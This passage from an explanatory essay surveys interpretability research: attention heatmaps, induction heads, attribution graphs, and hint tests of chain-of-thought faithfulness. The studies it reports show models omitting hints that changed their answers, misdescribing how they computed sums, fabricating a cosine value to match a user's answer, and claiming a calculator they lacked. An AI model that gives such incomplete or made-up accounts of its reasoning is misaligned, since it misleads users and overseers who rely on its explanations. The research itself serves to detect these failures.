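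A heatmap of layer 2 would highlight the city, while rollout ranks the hour slightly higher. Rollout improves on the heatmap, and *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that rollout agrees with gradient-based importance scores better than raw attention does.

Still, rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and averaging the heads can hide the one that mattered. Its scores also don't depend on the model's answer, so they cannot separate the evidence for "suspicious" from the evidence for "normal". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its scores as a description of how information would spread under rollout's assumptions, not of what happens to the model's vectors.

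*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a model that generates text. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. The comparison is a little unfair because rollout was meant for models that classify text, but an analyst today would most likely use a model that generates it.

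### Increasing attention to function tokens

Heatmaps and rollout are both based on the assumption that a token matters more if it receives more attention. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested this assumption on function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). Some researchers think these tokens help a model use earlier text. If they are useful because of the attention they receive, increasing that attention should improve the model's predictions.

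The experiment added a fixed bonus to the score of every function token before softmax, in all layers and heads. The largest bonus raised average attention to function tokens five positions back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Predictions mostly did not improve.

| Model | Runs | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
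| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Between +2.8 and −1.5 percentage points depending on distance, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 percentage points worse |

Inserting new commas at clause boundaries did less harm than inserting random content words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions, not through the attention they receive. This is plausible, but the random words were inserted at random places, so position may explain some of the difference.

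The study has other weaknesses. Dangal and Shakya confirmed only at a distance of 5 tokens that attention had moved, but many of their null results are at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also argue that the rate at which a model's attention declines with distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts, but their main comparison seems to contradict this. Attention declined faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA was also worse at picking the right name from four (58.5% against 84.0% at 80 tokens).

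The bonus experiment is better evidence. Because it changed every head at once, it counts against using attention averaged over a whole model to measure importance, but much less against studying particular heads.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the clearest example of attention heads with a readable pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally".

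1. At the first "Sally", an early head attends to the previous token, "Aunt", and adds the information that this name belongs to an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query that matches names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular.
3. Because of step 1, the key at "Sally" matches this query, so "Sally" gets a large attention weight.
4. The head copies "Sally" to the position of the second "Aunt", where it raises the probability that the next word is "Sally".

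A heatmap of the induction head shows only the weight in step 3. To check the other steps, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle information from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes. So if removing a single head makes no difference, the model may still have been using it.

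An induction head can also match text that is similar but not identical. Luger and colleagues found one that works on rhymes and attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In the login case, if the analyst's tool puts a few past logins and their labels into the prompt, an induction head could match the new login to a similar old one and copy the label "suspicious". If a head that researchers know to perform induction puts a large weight on an old label, that would be a good reason to change the label and see whether the verdict changes too.

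An attention head may have more than one function. Luger and colleagues describe a head that connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and consecutive line breaks. Among years, it attends strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986. A description based on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues split the token vectors used to compute each query and key into features, components that researchers can label with a meaning, such as "first name". The attention score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, plus terms for what the features don't capture. The largest terms show why the head gave a token a high score. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, treated the attention patterns as fixed and did not explain them.

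In one test, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question: whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't match. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

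This is much closer to an explanation of a decision than a heatmap is, because it identifies what the model compared and how the comparison affected the answer. Kamath and colleagues also found no clear evidence for the process they had expected, in which the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

Their method explains each score separately, but softmax makes the attention a token receives depend on the other tokens' scores too, so researchers still have to inspect a head manually to find out why it ignored a token. Some of the explanations are also incomplete. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to option B because its tokens carried a "correct answer" feature. The researchers could only partly trace how the model had determined that 1945 was correct, which is what a user would most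 want to know.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for a way to use attention without having to understand each head. They give every head a coefficient and add up:

**score of a token = Σ (coefficient of the head × attention weight in that head)**

The method learns the coefficients from ablations rather than setting them equal, which would give the ordinary average. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hid a new random half of the tokens 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's output changed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes as well as possible. The training takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but is needed only once per model.

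They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, using 400 new examples from each dataset. The method predicted the effects of ablation better than average attention or gradients did. It was about as good as running many new ablations for each answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Those ablations take at least 32 runs of the model per answer, while the learned method takes less than half the time of one run. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

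This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about what a model relied on, and that plain averaging loses much of it. An important weakness of the scores is that they are additive, so, like erasure tests, they have difficulty with verdicts for which either of two fields would have been enough.

It is also unclear how reliable such scores are when the model is wrong, which is when an analyst needs them most. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which applies a similar method to regions of an image, used attention data only from cases the model had answered correctly.

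### Influential sentences in a chain-of-thought

Attention can also connect parts of a model's written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that some heads carry interim results forward in a chain-of-thought, for instance by attending to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5".

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used attention to find the sentences that steer the rest of a chain of thought. They chose ten hard maths problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. Most heads spread their attention fairly widely over earlier sentences, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few. Those few sentences tend to state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, while calculations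 get little attention from these heads.

To test whether these sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues regenerated the chain 100 times from each sentence onwards. They compared what followed when the model wrote that sentence with what followed when it wrote something different. Attention from receiver heads correlated only weakly with influence on later sentences (0.22), with the two rankings sharing about 5% of their variance. Part of this correlation may come from a sentence's position in the chain, which affects the attention it receives.

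They also removed heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems, which was 64.1% with no heads removed. Removing 512 receiver heads reduced it to 27.7%. Removing the same number of heads from each layer, but mostly ones that were not receiver heads, reduced it to 37.3%. This difference is statistically significant, but it was much smaller with 256 heads removed (48.8% against 52.7%), and with 128 neither removal had a significant effect. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the attention they give a sentence is only a rough guide to its influence. Regenerating the chain is a better test, but it takes much more computation.

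Both methods need the full chain-of-thought, and the first also needs the attention weights, so a security team could use them only with an open-weight model.

### Training a model to use less attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model itself rather than how its attention is displayed. They gave each possible connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, then trained existing models further to keep as few gates open as possible. A constraint kept the models' next-token prediction error close to its original level.

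GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%. Prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B. Since a head can now close all its gates, it should also rely less on an attention sink.

The remaining patterns are much easier to read. In one task, GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, and the researchers counted the heads needed to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter. The original model needed 61 heads, while the sparse one needed 9, most of which showed clean induction patterns. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

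Draye and colleagues warn against treating these small circuits as complete explanations. The additional training also produces a different model. An explanation of the sparse model applies to the original only if both reach their answers in the same way, and similar error rates don't establish that. Using the sparse model itself for the decisions would avoid this problem, but the experiments only cover models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

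### When an attention pattern is evidence about a decision

An attention pattern is good evidence about a decision if it comes from heads whose effect on the output researchers have measured, in the same model and on similar inputs. The banana experiment meets this standard for one short question, and the learned coefficients meet a weaker version of it for whole datasets. A heatmap that averages all heads, or shows one head chosen because its pattern looked sensible, doesn't meet even the weaker version.

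The analyst with the locked-account decision can't check any of this personally, but can ask the vendor which heads the heatmap uses and whether anyone has compared its scores with ablations on login records. If the vendor doesn't know, the heatmap is at best a list of guesses. The analyst can disregard dark shading on the first token or on punctuation, which is probably an attention sink.

An attention heatmap can still save work as a list of guesses about which fields mattered. For a login record with 60 fields, removing each field in turn takes 60 runs of the model, and removing every pair takes another 1,770. Testing only the five darkest fields, alone and in pairs, takes 15. One more run with all five removed is worthwhile, because if the verdict is still "suspicious", the rest of the record was enough to produce it and the heatmap has missed something. These runs show what would have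 changed the verdict, so a tool that displays attention but doesn't let the analyst edit the record and rerun the model lacks the more useful feature.

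## Hints planted in the question and left out of the reasoning

Unlike a heatmap, a chain-of-thought can state reasons in words, but a reader can't tell from the text whether it leaves out something that influenced the model. In the hint test, researchers add one influence to the input themselves, so they know what to look for in the reasoning. Most claims that chains-of-thought are unfaithful rely on experiments of this kind.

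### How the test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to another option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches from A to C. If it stays at A, the cue apparently made no difference, so there was nothing to disclose.
4. Read the chain-of-thought in the cases that remain and count how many mention the cue.

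Suppose researchers plant a hint in each of 1,000 four-option questions. The model's answer switches to the hinted option 200 times, and 72 of those chains of thought mention the hint, a rate of 36%.

That is slightly unfair to the model. Models sometimes give a different answer when someone repeats a question, so a few of the 200 answers would have switched without the hint. The switches to options that nobody hinted at show roughly how many. If 40 answers moved to one of the two remaining options, that is 20 per option, and about 20 answers probably landed on the hinted option by chance as well. This leaves 180 switches that the hint caused, and a corrected rate of 72 out of 180, or 40%. In general:

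**corrected rate = chains that mention the hint ÷ (switches to the hinted option − switches to other options ÷ (number of options − 2))**

The correction assumes that a model changing its answer by chance is equally likely to switch to any of the other options. This is doubtful when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second attempt.

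### From GPT-3.5 to the first reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they rearranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models then often picked the option in that position for the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the chains of thought contained arguments for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

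Those models are long obsolete, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint:

- someone's opinion about the answer
- an answer the model had supposedly given earlier
- a visual pattern that marked one option
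- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a piece of code that revealed what the grader would accept
- an answer that came from unauthorised access to a system

On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates Anthropic reported were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful chains were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Faithfulness was lower on harder questions.

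### Twelve newer models and two ways of counting

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models released up to early 2026. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. They mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, but the rate was 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful.

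These rates look much better than those of Chen and colleagues, but they depend heavily on how the chains are judged. For the main results, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted every chain that contained one, and passed the rest to a panel of three other models. The overall rate under this method was 82.6%.

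| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every chain that followed the professor's opinion also mentioned it, but the judge thought only about half of them relied on it. Even a bare mention is very useful to users, because once they know the opinion was in the input, they can decide how much to trust the answer.

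Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that involve social pressure. That holds only for the stricter judge, since the phrase search ranks the professor's opinion as the hint that models acknowledge most. Young also describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, but in the paper's own figures Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh among the 12 models with one method and first with the other. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model.

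Studies differ widely on how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans that found 59%, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Young found 74.8% with one method and 94.8% with the other, and suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference from Chen and colleagues. A single rate therefore means very little without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions. Despite these differences, every model omitted some hints that had changed its answer.

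Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a rough keyword count. On average, hint-related words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, which may explain much of the gap. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the model's reasoning refers to it explicitly.

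### Asking the model afterwards

If a model's reasoning omits a hint, the user could ask about it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this in December 2025 with 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. Under a standard prompt, the models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta asked in a follow-up message whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning, the models said they had noticed the hint in 99.4% of trials.

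Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and deliberately leave them out. The evidence is weaker than that, for several reasons.

The 20.7% is a share of all trials with a hint, including those where the model ignored it, so it is not comparable with the rates above. In one example, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag, so the omission hid no apparent influence on the answer. The follow-up question also came in the same conversation, so the model could find the hint by processing the original question again, even if the hint had not affected its first answer. The follow-up question was also leading. In a separate experiment, when questions contained no hints but an instruction told models to check for them, the models still reported hints in 68.2% of trials.

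The study's counts also seem inconsistent. Models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 trials, and Mehta classes 317 of these as denials in the follow-up. But if about 99% of the follow-ups confirmed the hint, there should be only around 33 denials in total. Perhaps the models in those 317 trials said they had noticed the hint but that it had not influenced them. If so, asking afterwards failed in 83% of the trials where models had followed the hint without mentioning it, which is when asking matters most.

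Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints (21.8% instead of 20.7%). An explicit instruction to report hints raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment and to 85–90% in another. In a smaller comparison, accuracy dropped from 43.6% to 27.7% with this instruction, and models followed the misleading hint in 53.2% of trials instead of 29.5%. Mehta did not use the same questions in each condition, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, an analyst should be wary of adding "report anything that might have influenced you" to the prompt, because it may increase the influence and produce false alarms.

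### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues use these experiments, among other evidence, to argue that a chain-of-thought is not an adequate explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. They first circulated the paper in 2025 and have since revised it. In their view, a faithful chain has to meet four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the steps make a difference to the answer. If the model would still return "suspicious" after someone changed "the laptop is unknown" to "the laptop is known", that step was irrelevant.
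- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning, and the reasoning is not a justification for a verdict that the model reached on other grounds.
- Completeness: the chain includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every computation.
- Soundness: the steps follow the relevant standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or law.

A chain that omits a decisive hint fails on completeness, and usually on relevance and dependence too. In an example of a different failure, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The model must have obtained the 13 in some way that the chain doesn't show. The answer is still right, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model. Shortcuts that leave no trace in the text are harder to detect, and researchers have found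 some by looking inside the model.

The soundness condition is odd, because a chain that accurately reports a model's bad reasoning is still faithful in the sense Jacovi and Goldberg defined. Barez and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they say soundness is not a strict requirement, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The analyst is better off without the condition, since a faithful account of a weak reason, such as the hour of the login, is useful.

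To find out how much researchers rely on unverified chains of thought, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought. They had GPT-4o sort excerpts from each paper by the strength of its claims. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain being a faithful account of the model's computation. Most of these papers (18.6% of the total) relied on the chain in their method, for example by reading it to diagnose errors, and the other 3.1% relied on it for safety or deployment. Another 15.2% presented chains to people as explanations without relying on them for anything else.

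The share was higher in some sensitive fields, at 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems such as robots. These numbers are small. A language model first classified the papers, and people then checked those in the sensitive fields. The count does not cover practice since mid-2025, but it shows that the assumption was common well after Turpin and colleagues published their results.

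One objection is that people also rationalise their decisions, so the standard may be too strict for a machine. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a chain-of-thought without any check. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of the text, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways they may not inspect a colleague's brain. These are good reasons to demand checks, but they don't settle whether leaving out a hint makes a chain-of-thought unfaithful.

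### Is an incomplete chain unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving the hint out of a chain of thought doesn't prove the chain unfaithful. A transformer computes many things in parallel, and a short text has room for only some of them. A chain without the hint may therefore be incomplete but still contain the reasoning that led to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful.

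They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models with no special training for reasoning (two from the Llama 3 family and Gemma 3 4B) omitted the hint in at least 80% of the switched cases, whatever the dataset or type of hint. They then examined those "unfaithful" chains of thought with other tests.

The filler test replaces the whole chain with three dots. A chain passes if the answer changes, which shows that the chain mattered. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and for one model and hint, 60% did. Another test changes the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checks whether it gives a different answer without writing a chain. A chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. With the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains that Zaman and Srivastava could test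 this way passed.

Both tests measure whether the chain, or some of its content, is connected to the answer, so a chain can pass them and still fail the completeness condition.

**Sampling more chains.** If a model leaves out the hint only because a chain has to be selective, some other chain for the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 responses per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k such chains mentions the hint:

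**faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

Here n is the number of chains that switched, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. If 3 of 10 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 0.30 and faithful@5 is 0.92.

With a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, taking more samples hardly raised the measure for any of the small models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness. They consider it inconsistent with models being faithful at random, partly because the measure rises steadily and partly because it rises for only one kind of hint.

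Neither argument is convincing. Under its formula, faithful@k can never fall as k grows. If every chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@k would reach 0.89 with 16 chains. With a 0.1% chance, it would stay below 0.02, which looks flat on a graph. The different curves could therefore simply reflect different chances of a mention. The language model that identified the mentions was also unreliable. Judged against manual labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained no hint words, and their conclusions held. But false alarms distort faithful@k most, because one among 16 chains is enough to count the hint as mentioned.

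**Separating two routes.** The best evidence in the paper comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain. The researchers combine questions and chains from different runs and record the probability of the hinted answer. Suppose the results are these:

| Question | Chain | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 |
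| With hint | Written without hint | 0.30 |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 0.45 |

The direct effect of the hint is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The indirect effect, through the chain, is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. If the model had made up the chain only after settling on an answer, the indirect effect should be about zero.

The indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models when the hint was a professor's opinion, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer key in the metadata, and the indirect effect was larger for the visual pattern. Zaman and Srivastava also found indirect effects in several settings for two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. With the metadata hint, however, Qwen's chains made the hinted answer less likely.

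The hint changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer, so it is wrong to dismiss such chains as decoration. Barez and colleagues mention the paper's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but respond that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

Like the earlier disagreement about attention, this one is largely about what an explanation has to include. Barez and colleagues require a chain to report only the critical causes. The hint test keeps only cases where the answer switched to the hint, so the hint was critical in all of them except any that switched by chance. Calling its omission "compression" is therefore too generous, even if the rest of the chain is accurate.

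### When the user needed to know about the hint

Suppose the login record includes a comment from a colleague on the night shift: "Looks like a break-in to me." The model returns "suspicious," and its reasoning discusses only the city and the laptop. The analyst, who has also read the comment, thinks that two independent assessments agree. But if the comment changed the model's verdict, the analyst has counted the colleague's assessment twice.

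The mediation results make this problem worse, because the comment may have led the model to write a stronger case against the login than it otherwise would have, and that case may then have produced the verdict. The chain of thought would accurately record the last stage of the process but still mislead the analyst about how far to trust the verdict. An intruder could exploit the same weakness by naming a laptop "IT-approved loaner", if the tool passes device names to the model.

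Some users don't need to know about every hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that consistent faithfulness is a very high bar, and that most safety analyses may not require it. METR, which evaluates AI models, prefers to think of the chain as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks that need memory or planning. On this view, a model working through a long problem will probably leave signs of it in the text. This is reassuring for someone watching for elaborate misbehaviour but helps the analyst much less, because a model can adopt a colleague's opinion without writing down any steps.

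The published rates may also be too optimistic for everyday use. Young and Mehta used only hints that pointed to wrong answers, but a colleague's comment is often right. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An unreported hint that is right doesn't harm the answer, but it makes the user overestimate what the model can work out by itself.

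None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Because their developers don't release the raw reasoning, an outside researcher could only check whether a summary mentions the hint. The analyst can more simply delete the comment and run the record again, though this works only for influences the analyst thinks to test. A vendor could add comments like this one to a thousand old login records and tell customers how often the displayed reasoning leaves them out.

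## Arithmetic done one way and described another

A hint test only detects influences that researchers planted. To check a model's account of how it reached an answer more generally, researchers have to compare the account with the computation that produced the answer, which is rarely possible. Two-digit addition is simple enough to trace. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, adds 36 and 59, and asked the model how it had reached its answer.

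### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model works out the sum's last digit and approximate size in parallel.

| Path | What the model combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is about 92 |

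The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The estimate can therefore be a few units off without spoiling the answer. (The full picture also includes a path of intermediate precision.)

For the last digit, the model uses a memorised table, with features that respond to particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why it needs one. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature could detect that two numbers add up to 5. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But the same four numbers also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's totals for the two pairs of sums are equal:

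**total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)**

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table provides.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model gave the method that schools teach: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to do sums through a training process that keeps whatever works, but learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text. People seldom write explanations that describe estimating 92 and looking up the last digit.

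The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the final digit, 5, and it describes a valid way to check the sum. But the model gave it only when asked, after answering. The example is therefore strong evidence against trusting explanations that a model gives afterwards, but much weaker evidence against trusting chain-of-thought.

The model also uses the same table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Given a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

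### Building and checking an attribution graph

The researchers obtained these results with attribution graphs, which show how a model's features influence one another and its answer. They build a graph in five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. The original neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.
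2. Run the replacement on one prompt. Keep the attention patterns of the original model, and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that matter least for the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and connection points, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.
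5. Label the remaining features by reading texts in which they are active, and group similar ones by hand.

The calculation in step 3 is simple:

**contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection**

If the feature for 6 and 9 has an activation of 4, and its connection to the "ends in 5" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all the contributions to it.

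Because of the corrections in step 2, the graph always reproduces the model's answer, even if the original model reached it in another way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph by reversing the activations of selected features in the original model. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. However, when they suppressed "ends in 9", the answer was 91, and by the same logic it should have been 92. The experiments support two separate paths, but the graph doesn't capture everything that happens in them.

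Some of these tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to, because the procedure guarantees certain effects on other features regardless of what the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, and even the successful cases they published cover only a small fraction of what the model computes. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, before any follow-up tests. The analyst with the locked-account decision couldn't wait that long, and couldn't build a graph for a commercial model without its developer's help. Finding nothing suspicious in a graph is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because Lindsey and colleagues think the method would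 quite likely miss a computation that matters for safety.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a real chain-of-thought. The problem required the cosine of 23423, multiplied by 5, and the user mentioned having worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. It nevertheless gave the cosine as 0.8, which produces exactly 4 when multiplied by 5. (The correct value is about 0.755 in radians or 0.92 in degrees.)

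In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently arrived at the new one.

Two comparisons make this more convincing. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion did not change its result. When it had to find the cosine without a suggestion, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and concluded that the model was guessing, although their method might have missed one.

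An ordinary hint test would only record whether the chain mentioned the user's answer. Here the model also made up an intermediate result to fit that answer. If an analyst types "I'd say about 80" into a tool that calculates a risk score from several components, the model could choose component values that add up to 80, and the analyst would take this as confirmation. It is safer to ask for the score before suggesting one. The analyst could also start again with a suggestion of 30 and see whether the components change, which requires no access to the model's internals.

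The experiment is limited because the problem was artificial and the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

### Mismatches that appear in the text

Sometimes the text alone shows that something is wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases without planting hints.

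Researchers asked 15 widely used models, and one base model for comparison, 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second question 126 times out of 200, which contradicts its first answer. One of those answers gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

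Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one of them and the error matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Sonnet's rate was slightly higher with the longest budget. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information with the short budget but made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" with the longest one.

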